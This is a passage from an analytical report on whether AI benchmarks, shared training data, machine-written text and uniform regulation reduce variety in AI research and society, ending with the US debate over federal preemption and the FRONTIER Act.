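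Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and then stayed roughly flat from 2017. Weitzman diversity mostly rose and levelled off earlier. Diversity therefore stopped growing while the number of papers rose sharply, which is weaker evidence of narrowing than a decline would be. The finding also concerns shares of the field, and a topic can lose share while gaining papers. One that falls from 10 per cent of 1,000 papers to 2 per cent of 10,000 goes from 100 papers to 200. The number of people working on a topic probably matters more to its survival than their share of the field. The study by Lu and colleagues, which runs to 2025, found attention concentrating on fewer keywords after 2017, but it also measures shares.

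Klinger and colleagues also compared companies with other institutions. In equal-sized samples of papers, company research was narrower on all three measures, and papers involving companies received about twice as many citations on average. But when they compared individual organisations and adjusted for how much each published, most of the estimated gaps were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading universities, including Stanford and MIT. In a later summary, Mateos-Garcia and Klinger concede that concentration might make research more efficient by keeping people out of dead ends.

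Cebrian and colleagues studied where benchmarks for language models come from. They found that three countries (the United States, China and Britain) produced 83 per cent of them, and that the Gini coefficient for the number of benchmarks per country was 0.889. These figures are not adjusted for how many AI researchers each country has. They also come from a registry that favours well-documented projects in English, and the researchers used a language model to work out where each author worked.

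They measured influence separately, by combining citations with the number of programmers who had bookmarked a benchmark's code. Three institutions held nearly half of this influence. The paper also gives a Gini coefficient of about 0.89 for influence, but its robustness checks start from 0.675, so the level is uncertain. They found no statistically clear trend over time. The institution that publishes a benchmark is only a rough guide to what the benchmark contains, since a single university could publish tests of very different abilities.

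None of these studies establishes that benchmarks caused any narrowing. A better test would track areas of research before and after they adopted a dominant benchmark, and compare them with similar areas that never had one.

### Who decides what counts as progress?

Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, are concerned more with who controls the standard than with the amount of variety. Anyone can publish a benchmark, but few people can get everyone else to use it. Those who can are mostly well-funded companies and elite universities, and they decide which abilities other researchers work to improve. The same companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products.

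Research on less widely spoken languages is one example of how shared benchmarks can narrow AI research. Most popular benchmarks for language models test only English. A team that greatly improves a model's Yoruba will not score higher on them, and a company has little reason to pay for Yoruba training data that won't raise its score. Multilingual benchmarks are often translations of English ones, so the team's work raises its score only if it helps the model answer questions that English speakers came up with.

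Branford and Kraft call this an avoidable structural injustice, meaning that it mostly results from ordinary, well-meant decisions, but that some participants have the power to change it and have not. One objection is that frontier research is expensive, so someone will always be left out. They reply that this seems inevitable only because the field has defined progress as what expensive systems do well. They are partly right, since a benchmark that counted energy use would favour different teams. But training a capable general-purpose model would still be expensive whatever the benchmarks measured.

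Lack of power also can't explain every gap in benchmarks. In *BenCSSmark*, Chatelain, Ollion and colleagues (2026) ask why benchmarks include so few social science tasks when social scientists produce dozens of carefully labelled datasets every year. Part of their answer is that companies will pay for hate-speech detection but not for finding populism in old newspapers. The rest is that social scientists disagree about what populism is, design new categories for each study and seldom publish their data in a common format. Chatelain and colleagues responded by collecting 27 French datasets into a benchmark. Model developers may not use it, which is the difficulty that Branford and Kraft describe.

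### The hardware lottery

In 2020 Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, offered another explanation for why some ideas succeed, which she called the hardware lottery. An idea succeeds partly because it suits the computers and software available at the time, and a better idea can fail because it doesn't. Suppose a new method needs half as many calculations as the usual one, but in an irregular order that makes a standard AI chip run at a tenth of its normal speed. The new method will take five times as long, and most people will conclude that it doesn't work.

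Neural networks themselves lagged behind other AI techniques for decades. Klinger and colleagues recount that researchers had many of the key ideas by the 1980s but could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s. By then manufacturers had developed graphics processors for video games, which were also well suited to the arithmetic that neural networks require. The success of neural networks then attracted investment in more such chips, which strengthened their lead over other techniques. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger suggest that without graphics processors, other techniques might have prevailed.

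AlexNet fits both explanations, because it won on ImageNet and its creators trained it on two gaming processors. But the explanations have different practical consequences. If benchmarks keep researchers on the same methods, new benchmarks should bring neglected methods back fairly cheaply. If chips are the obstacle, new benchmarks will help only the neglected methods that can do well on existing chips, and the rest will need new chips. Neural networks may also have won because they are better than the alternatives for most purposes. The long delay shows that a good idea can go unused for decades until suitable hardware exists, but it doesn't show that other equally good ideas are going unused now.

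### What common tests are good for

A shared benchmark can help an unpopular idea. In 2012 most computer vision specialists did not use neural networks, and many doubted them. That year AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet competition by a margin that was much harder to dismiss than an argument would have been, because the field accepted the test. Without ImageNet, the field might have taken longer to adopt neural networks.

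Shared benchmarks have other advantages, according to Koch and colleagues: rich institutions pay to collect and label the data, so poorer ones can take part, and everyone can see whether a result is an improvement without waiting for peer review. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects general intelligence as the field's goal, but still counts precise measurement among the strongest catalysts of progress.

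Shared tests also limit selective reporting. Suppose five equally good developers compete on ten unrelated tests. Each has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of coming first on at least one, so nearly all can advertise a victory. Developers do report selectively. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), this was the explicit reason for creating HELM, a project that runs many language models through the same broad set of tests.

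Years of competition on ImageNet produced models that really were better at that kind of task, which eases the concern that progress on a shared benchmark is illusory. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order.

### Benchmarks change, but does the kind of task?

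Two prominent benchmarks came to an end in 2026. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real software projects, and a computer marks each solution by running tests on it. In February, OpenAI recommended dropping it, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them (about 82 problems, or one in six of the whole set) had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model that remembered the expected solution could therefore outscore a model that had worked out a different but correct solution.

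Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. A test that nearly all the best models pass can no longer show which of them is better.

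With turnover this fast, the field is unlikely to get stuck on any one benchmark. Cebrian and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a simulation in which evaluators tend to choose whichever benchmark is already popular. Without new benchmarks, one ended up with nearly all the attention. A small supply of new ones was enough to prevent this, and did far more than making evaluators avoid overused benchmarks. The paper puts the threshold at about one new benchmark for every 10,000 evaluators. Each run had only 10,000 steps, so that rate would add just one benchmark per run on average, and the exact figure deserves some caution.

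But new benchmarks may resemble the ones they replace. ImageNet, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath test very different abilities, but a computer can mark all three, by comparing the answer with a stored one or running a check on it. Automatic marking is attractive mostly because it is cheaper. If an expert charges 20 dollars to mark an answer, marking 1,000 answers from each of 50 versions of a model costs a million dollars, while a computer does it for very little. Developers can also use automatic marking during training, to reward a model for each correct answer. So the abilities that are easiest to test are also among the easiest to improve. It is harder to test or improve how useful a model is to a grieving person, or to a teacher who works with it for a year.

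There is also evidence that benchmarks have become more varied. Cebrian and colleagues counted one category of benchmark in 2016 and fourteen in 2024, including safety and reasoning. But their registry covers only tests with public data and code, so it would largely miss a move towards human judgement. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, is a popular exception to automatic marking.

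Developers have also automated the scoring of qualities that people disagree about. Many researchers, for example, use a program called Perspective API to measure how toxic a model's language is. A 2025 study by Nogara and colleagues, cited by Chatelain and colleagues, found that Perspective API rates German text as more toxic than comparable English text. A developer who relied on those scores could make a model needlessly cautious in German and record this as an improvement in safety.

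### How a composite score hides a choice of values

One response to the faults of single benchmarks is to combine several into an index. Someone then has to decide how much each test counts, such as how much weight to give a mathematics test relative to a test of medical advice.

| System | Mathematics | Medical advice | Equal weights | Weights of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 50 | 70 | 66 |
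| Y | 60 | 75 | 67.5 | 69 |

System X ranks above System Y if mathematics counts for more than about 45 per cent of the total, and below it otherwise. Further testing couldn't settle the right weight, because that depends on what people want the system for. A hospital and an engineering firm could accept every score in the table and sensibly buy different systems.

Equal weights are also a choice. If the index's publisher adds a second mathematics test and weights all three tests equally, mathematics makes up two-thirds of the total. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids setting weights by hand by estimating from the results how difficult and how informative each benchmark is. But someone still has to choose which benchmarks to include, and an ability that none of them tests gets no weight.

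Averages can also hide weaknesses within a single benchmark. Suppose 95 per cent of the questions are in English and 5 per cent in Swahili. A model that scores 90 in English and 20 in Swahili averages 86.5, and beats one that scores 85 in both. Branford and Kraft point to experiments by Uzunoglu and colleagues (2025) in which averages hid weaknesses of this kind.

### Benchmark portfolios and their cost

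A portfolio of benchmarks keeps the scores separate, so that buyers can apply their own weights. To preserve variety in research, it should include tests on which currently neglected methods might do well. Mateos-Garcia and Klinger suggest measures that expose the limitations of dominant methods, such as their energy use. Ten more automatically marked mathematics tests would add little, just as a second, nearly identical alternative adds nothing to option value. A larger portfolio also gives developers more chances to pick a flattering result, unless they all have to report every result.

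Branford and Kraft want regulators to go further and rely on local evaluations, designed with help from the people affected and repeated as circumstances change. This would suit a hospital deciding whether to use a particular system, but it would be less helpful to a researcher testing whether a new method is better in general, because results from different places would be hard to compare. Choosing a system for local use and comparing methods in general probably need different tests.

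Someone also has to pay for new benchmarks. Suppose a good one costs 500,000 dollars to build and lasts 14 months, as FrontierMath Tier 4 did. Maintaining a set of ten would then cost about 4.3 million dollars a year, which a frontier developer could easily afford but most university groups could not. But a developer that funds a test may gain an advantage on it. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, and Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and promoted it partly with FrontierMath results. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Public money would avoid that conflict of interest, though a public body would then have to choose which abilities to test.

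## Do shared data and machine-written text reduce variety?

Developers train language models on public web pages, archives licensed from publishers, conversations with users, and text generated by other models. Rival developers use many of the same web pages, and a growing share of those pages contains machine-written text. There is fairly good evidence that AI makes different people's writing more alike. The evidence that machine-written text will ruin future models, or trap people in false beliefs, is much weaker.

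### Where the text comes from

Common Crawl has collected hundreds of billions of web pages since 2008. Developers usually filter out duplicates and low-quality pages before training, and some publish the resulting collections. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues compared three of these, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). About 10.1 million web domains appear in all three, which is 64 per cent of the domains in C4 but 22 per cent of those in Dolma, a much larger collection. Shared domains are a rough guide to shared text, because two collections can hold different pages from the same site.

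Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to refuse crawlers (programs that download pages automatically). The file has no legal force, but owners can name the crawlers they refuse. Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 domains and found that refusals rose sharply in the year to April 2024. Sites that completely refused at least one major AI or archive crawler supplied about 1 per cent of the text in the three collections in mid-2023 and 5 to 7 per cent a year later. Among the largest sites, the share rose from under 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent.

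Refusals to OpenAI covered the most text from C4's largest sites, at 26 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for Common Crawl and 4 per cent for Meta. This favours less prominent developers. But a refusal to Common Crawl affects everyone who relies on its free copies, including universities, while a rich company can buy text it may no longer crawl. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that some news sites refused all the popular AI crawlers except one, which they allowed because of a licensing agreement. Such deals could make rival models less alike, since only one of them is trained on the text, but they could also make it harder for a newcomer to catch up.

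When websites refuse AI crawlers, they also change the mix of sites available for training. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) examined 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites. In May 2025, 60 per cent of the reputable sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of the misinformation sites. If a developer avoided every site that refused any AI crawler, the share of misinformation sites would rise from 17 per cent of the full sample to 32 per cent of the sites left. The effect on real models is probably smaller, because most crawlers are refused by fewer sites and developers can filter out sites they distrust.

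Owners also express their wishes outside robots.txt. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) audited a large image collection and found that metadata, copyright notices and watermarks each flagged mostly different images, so counts from robots.txt alone miss many refusals. According to *terms.txt* (2026), more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots with mixed uses, so a site that blocks AI training may also disappear from search results.

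For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran AI-writing detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the detectors' estimated errors. They estimate that 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. The share was 27.5 per cent on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses and local clubs, and 11.6 per cent on the most connected. These figures include pages that AI only edited, so AI may have written much less than a quarter of the words.

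### Model collapse

Training on machine-written text could degrade future models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes model collapse, in which each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output. The models lose rare cases early on. Later, their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

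A normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, shows how this happens. Take 100 random numbers from a bell curve with a variance of 1, and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. The new curve's variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Since that mean sits in the middle of the sample, the distances come out slightly too small, and the expected variance is 99/100 = 0.99. Then draw 100 numbers from the new curve, fit another curve to them, and repeat. The expected variance falls by 1 per cent each time, so after 100 generations it is

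0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The typical result is worse than this average, because a few runs widen by chance and pull the average up. Half of all runs end with a variance below about 0.13. Correcting the 1 per cent bias doesn't solve the problem. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still shrinks to zero with an estimator that is right on average. With such an estimator, the expected variance in the example would stay at 1, but half of all runs would be below about 0.36 after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that single runs are what matter, since nobody can afford to train a large language model many times and average the results.

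Rare material is the most likely to be lost. If one text in 200 is in a particular dialect, a random sample of 100 texts has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. A model trained only on a sample without the dialect can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model, OPT-125m, by training each generation on text generated by the previous one. The models got worse at predicting real Wikipedia text, but only slightly when each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original data.

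### What happens when the old data stay

Web data remains available after a model is trained on it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore compared replacing old training data with adding to it. They trained successive small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew when each model's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old. Adding data helped less with a model that generated faces. Its errors still rose slowly, and the faces seemed to lose details such as glasses.

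The same change preserves most of the bell curve's variance. If each generation fits its curve to all the numbers so far, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent in the first generation, 0.25 per cent in the second and 0.11 per cent in the third, because each new batch is a smaller part of the total. The losses never add up to more than about 1.6 per cent. After 100 generations, only 1 per cent of the numbers are original, but the expected variance is still about 0.98.

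Part of the remaining dispute is over how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. Suppose a model's error is 10 when it trains on human text and levels off at 13 when machine-written text accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues would say the model had avoided collapse, because the error stopped rising. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) compares the error with what the same amount of natural data would achieve, so a large enough gap would count as collapse. There are also more pessimistic results, such as a proof cited in *Context Collapse* (2026) that even 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as it gets more data.

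Filtering is a more practical worry. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) studies a simplified model in which a screening step chooses which features to keep before training. In that model, accumulating data helps only if the screening step keeps the features that matter. By analogy, if a developer's filter removes a dialect as low-quality text, keeping the original pages won't preserve that dialect in the training data.

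Experiments closer to real training give mixed results. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. With large amounts of data, training on a mixture of one-third machine-rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than training on web text alone. Training only on model-written textbooks gave notably worse results. These experiments covered only one generation of synthetic data, and they mostly measured average error, which can fall even as rare material disappears.

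Schaeffer and colleagues think a catastrophic decline is unlikely, but they expect models to lose some rare material, at an unknown rate. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. Model collapse is a poor reason to expect AI progress to stop, but it does justify checking how models handle minority languages and unusual cases.

### When people and models learn from each other

A similar loop could form between chatbots and their users. Users tell a chatbot what they think, developers train the next version on what users say and prefer, and users then treat its answers as independent advice. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (ICML 2025) that this could lead a population to settle on false beliefs that are hard to change.

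In their formal model, one AI system and a number of users all try to estimate an unknown quantity from noisy measurements. The AI learns every user's current belief and gives it some weight, and each user does the same with the AI's belief. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. The users don't realise that the AI's belief already includes theirs, so they count the same evidence twice. Each round trip multiplies this recycled confidence by

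number of users × AI's trust in each user × each user's trust in the AI.

With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product of the three numbers is 0.81, so the recycled confidence fades and everyone eventually finds the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, and 50 round trips multiply the confidence about 14,000 times. New measurements arrive too slowly to outweigh it, so the errors in the earliest ones become permanent.

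Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so millions of users don't guarantee a product above 1. Fact-checking and abilities that models gain without human opinions also work against the loop. The theorem doesn't establish how wrong the group will be, so the permanent error could be trivial.

The researchers then used a small OpenAI model to simulate 100 people who discussed four questions from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that had read everyone's views. On each question, opinions clustered near one extreme. But a single model played all the people and the authority, the researchers instructed the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and no new evidence arrived. The simulation makes the loop more plausible but doesn't show how strong it would be among real people.

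Qiu and colleagues looked for real-world evidence in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They arranged the concepts in users' messages in a tree, from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts were. In their main test, which covered concepts related to morality, politics or religion, diversity turned downward at all three GPT version switches in the data. They also followed the most active 1 per cent of users, adjusting for time, language and other factors. All six versions of this second test pointed to a lasting fall after the switches, but only two results were statistically significant, and the result from the main version was not.

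Several other things could explain these falls. A new version might refuse more political questions, so users stop asking them, or it might be better at one popular task and attract more people who want that. A news event in the same weeks could focus users on one subject. The trends over the year were also inconsistent, with the diversity of value-related concepts falling among GPT-4 users but rising among GPT-3.5 Turbo users. People who ask about fewer subjects haven't necessarily changed their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the falls occurred, and suggest randomised experiments with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

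### Better writing, fewer ideas

Randomised experiments on writing offer clearer evidence. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI-generated ideas made stories better but more alike. Padmakumar and He found that essays also became less varied when people wrote them with a model. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users each had more ideas, but the group's ideas were more alike because ChatGPT suggested similar ones to different people.

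Less variety can be bad for readers even if every writer benefits. Suppose 100 writers each have a different idea, with a 5 per cent chance that any one idea is outstanding. The chance of at least one outstanding idea is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99 per cent. Now suppose an AI doubles each idea's chance to 10 per cent but gives the group only ten different ideas. The chance of at least one outstanding idea falls to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent.

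The effect seems to depend on when people use AI. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from an AI, and some had an AI polish the explanation of their own metaphor. The table shows how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others in its group, so lower numbers mean more variety.

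| Writers | No AI | AI suggests ideas | AI polishes explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI ideas made both groups' metaphors more alike. Polishing had little effect on the metaphors but made the explanations more uniform in style. Independent raters gave higher creativity scores to writers who had used AI ideas, so individuals have a reason to use them even though this makes the group's output less varied. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and metaphors are a small part of writing.

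Dong and Yakura also had language models imitate each participant's background. Every simulated group was less varied than every human group, including the people who had used AI ideas. However, the coding agents that Alizadeh and colleagues tested were at least as varied as human teams in how they analysed data.

### Which losses can people undo?

Developers can undo some of these losses if they keep an archive of human text. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that a collapsed model is nearly impossible to recover. But if a model has lost a dialect, its developer can train a new model on older text that includes it. Schaeffer and colleagues note that frontier developers have already collected large amounts of human text. Storing it costs little compared with training a model.

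Archives can only supply text that someone wrote and saved. Longpre and colleagues point out that restrictions on crawling affect non-profit archives as well as companies. Pages that disappear before anyone copies them are lost. As machine-written text spreads, new human text will also become harder to identify. Shumailov and colleagues therefore expect records of people's interactions with AI to become more valuable, which would benefit the companies with the most users.

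Languages and practices are harder to restore because they depend on people who know how to use them. A library of recipes or folk tales preserves the words but not the skill of the cooks and storytellers. Hebrew returned to everyday speech after many centuries, but it had a large literature, and people had never stopped praying and writing in it. A language with a few hundred elderly speakers and almost no written texts has much less to rebuild from.

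AI could speed up such losses if people switch to English because chatbots handle it better. They would then write less in their own language, leaving less text to train the next model. Many languages were already declining before chatbots existed, and nobody has yet measured how much AI adds to the decline. AI could also help people keep using their languages. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, non-native speakers could work with the AI in their own language and have it translate the result into English. Among the writers who used AI, those who did this tended to produce the most varied metaphors. But they had chosen which language to work in, so the translation may not be the cause.

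## Should AI have one set of rules or many?

If several governments write their own rules for AI, they can compare results, and a bad rule harms fewer people. If they share one set of rules, companies spend less on compliance and developers can't move to wherever the rules are weakest. In the United States, the debate over this trade-off is about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Internationally, the debate is about whether AI needs a central international body.

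### When several rulebooks help

Suppose any new AI rule has a 20 per cent chance of being badly flawed. If a national government writes one rule, there is a 20 per cent chance that everybody lives under a flawed rule. If ten equally populous states write their own rules and make independent mistakes, on average two of them will have flawed rules. The expected share of people under a flawed rule is 20 per cent either way. Having ten rules lowers that share only if states with flawed rules notice that their neighbours are doing better and copy them.

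The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made the classic case for experimenting with rules in 1932, when he wrote that a state could serve as a laboratory and try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Some AI rules meet that condition. If a state's weak rule on hiring software leads to unfair rejections, most of the people harmed will be looking for work there. But if a weak rule on frontier models lets a developer release a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, the victims could live anywhere. If each of ten independent rules has a 20 per cent chance of being flawed, there is an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) that at least one is flawed, and a careless developer could release a dangerous model under that rule.

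Rare disasters are also hard to learn from. Suppose a good rule halves the annual chance of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Over five years, a state with the good rule has a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a catastrophe and a state with the bad rule has a 90 per cent chance, so regulators would learn almost nothing by comparing the two. They could compare near misses instead, but a state that demands more reports will record more incidents. Variety in rules is much more informative about common harms, such as discrimination in hiring.

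States sometimes copy what works. The political scientist Craig Volden found in 2006 that states tended to copy the children's health insurance policies of states that had succeeded in covering more poor children. But that programme produced comparable figures for every state. In a 2022 study of hundreds of state policies, the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Woojin Kim found that political similarity had become the best predictor of which states adopt the same ones. States may also experiment too little. The economist Susan Rose-Ackerman pointed out in 1980 that a state bears the losses from its own failures, while others can copy its successes without sharing the risk. Arthur found the same problem with early adopters of a technology.

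AI laws have so far spread without evidence of how well they work. In December 2025, New York agreed to bring its RAISE Act closer to California's SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026, so nobody could yet know its effects.

### What one rulebook saves

Suppose a company spends $400,000 to comply with one state's AI law and $50,000 to adapt that work to each further state. Complying in all fifty states would cost $400,000 + 49 × $50,000 = $2.85 million. A frontier developer that spends billions could easily pay this, but a company with revenue of $5 million could not. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade association CCIA, warned on a panel in December 2026 that smaller businesses would bear especially heavy costs, and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance was too difficult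 (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

State rules can also contradict each other. Schruers gave the example of laws that require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep to do it. States could also define AI products differently, so a company would not know which of its products each law covered.

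Developers can escape some strict state laws by moving, depending on what the law regulates. If California regulates every model sold there, a developer that moves its offices to Texas still has to comply or give up its Californian customers. Rules on how companies train models or use them internally are easier to escape, because a developer can move that work to another state and keep selling in California. Some of the worst risks from frontier models could arise before release, so the ease of escaping these rules is a good reason to make them national. It is also a reason for international rules, since companies can leave the country too.

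### The American fight over preemption

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The vote overstates opposition to federal preemption of state laws, because the moratorium offered no comparable federal safeguards and even its main advocate, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. A later attempt to add preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

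President Trump then tried to act without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order required the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. States whose laws the Commerce Department considers "onerous" could also lose part of a federal broadband fund. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each of these efforts. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports EPIC director Alan Butler's argument that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

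Butler is right that an executive order by itself cannot displace a state law. The task force must persuade a court that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that would treat laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law either. A state can still decide that defending its law would cost too much.

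Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements". Colorado was able to revise its law without waiting for Congress, which supporters of state regulation could count as an advantage. But the original act was not due to take effect until the end of June, so there was no chance to see how it worked.

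The White House also opposed a Republican bill in Utah. The bill, proposed by state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required developers of the largest models to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February 2026, administration officials wrote to the state Senate leader that they were "categorically opposed" to it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

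In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would impose duties on frontier developers and preempt state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). More than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption, among them 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They expected technology companies to use the clause in court to strike down other state measures. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, objected that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

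### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft into 11 bills, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. They introduced the safety rules in July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. The text, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models that take more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and developers' duties grow with their size:

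- Every developer of such a model must publish a report on its abilities and risks before or when releasing it.
- A developer must also publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit if, over three years, it has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- If those figures exceed $5 billion and reach $10 billion, a licensed outside organisation must also assess whether the developer's safeguards are adequate.

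The bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. States could not easily replace this power. LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in a commentary on the June draft that the federal government had been improvising with legal powers not designed for frontier AI.

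Section 9(b) would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosing how they manage catastrophic risks, submitting to outside audits, and reporting incidents. States would keep their general laws, their rules for people and businesses that use AI, their protections for children and their rules on government purchases. "New" might cover only obligations that states create after the bill becomes law. But the sponsors clearly want to reach existing laws, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

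The federal duties cover fewer companies than the ban on state duties does. Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-5's training puts the model below the federal threshold. A developer whose largest model was that size would have no duties under the bill. But Section 9 defines a developer without any threshold, so states apparently couldn't make that company disclose its catastrophic risks. A court might read the section more narrowly, because its headings refer to "frontier AI".

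The threshold could also become outdated. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise it by regulation but not lower it. If better methods let developers build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computation, the model could fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that state laws would lose their force immediately, while the market for outside assessments would take years to develop. Large developers would also have up to a year to publish their safety frameworks. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the June draft would have protected employees who reported problems, but ARI says the July bill gives them no way to report a violation.

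ARI also objected that the preemption has no expiry date. On the December panel, Fiefia criticised a three-year freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The June draft had that limit, but the July bill would bind states until Congress changed the law, so his objection applies even more strongly to it.

The bill does keep some variety within its single standard. Each assessment organisation would propose its own tests and methods, and could lose its licence if new technology made them obsolete. State attorneys general who opted in could help enforce the law. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the same arrangement in the June draft would prevent the federal government from becoming a single point of failure. But developers would choose among the licensed organisations and might prefer a lenient one.

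Some critics of the June draft later supported the narrower bill. The consumer group Public Knowledge endorsed the bill after its sponsors limited preemption to catastrophic risks, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

### From a ceiling to a floor

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a new summary of the bill that changes Section 9(b) to floor preemption, under which federal law would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The table compares how the three versions would probably affect different state laws.

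| State law | June draft | July bill | November summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclosure stricter than the federal rule | Displaced | Displaced | Survives |
| Safety disclosure weaker than the federal rule | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |
| Public summaries of training data, as in California's AB 2013 | Displaced | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| Rules for businesses that use AI | Survives | Survives | Survives |

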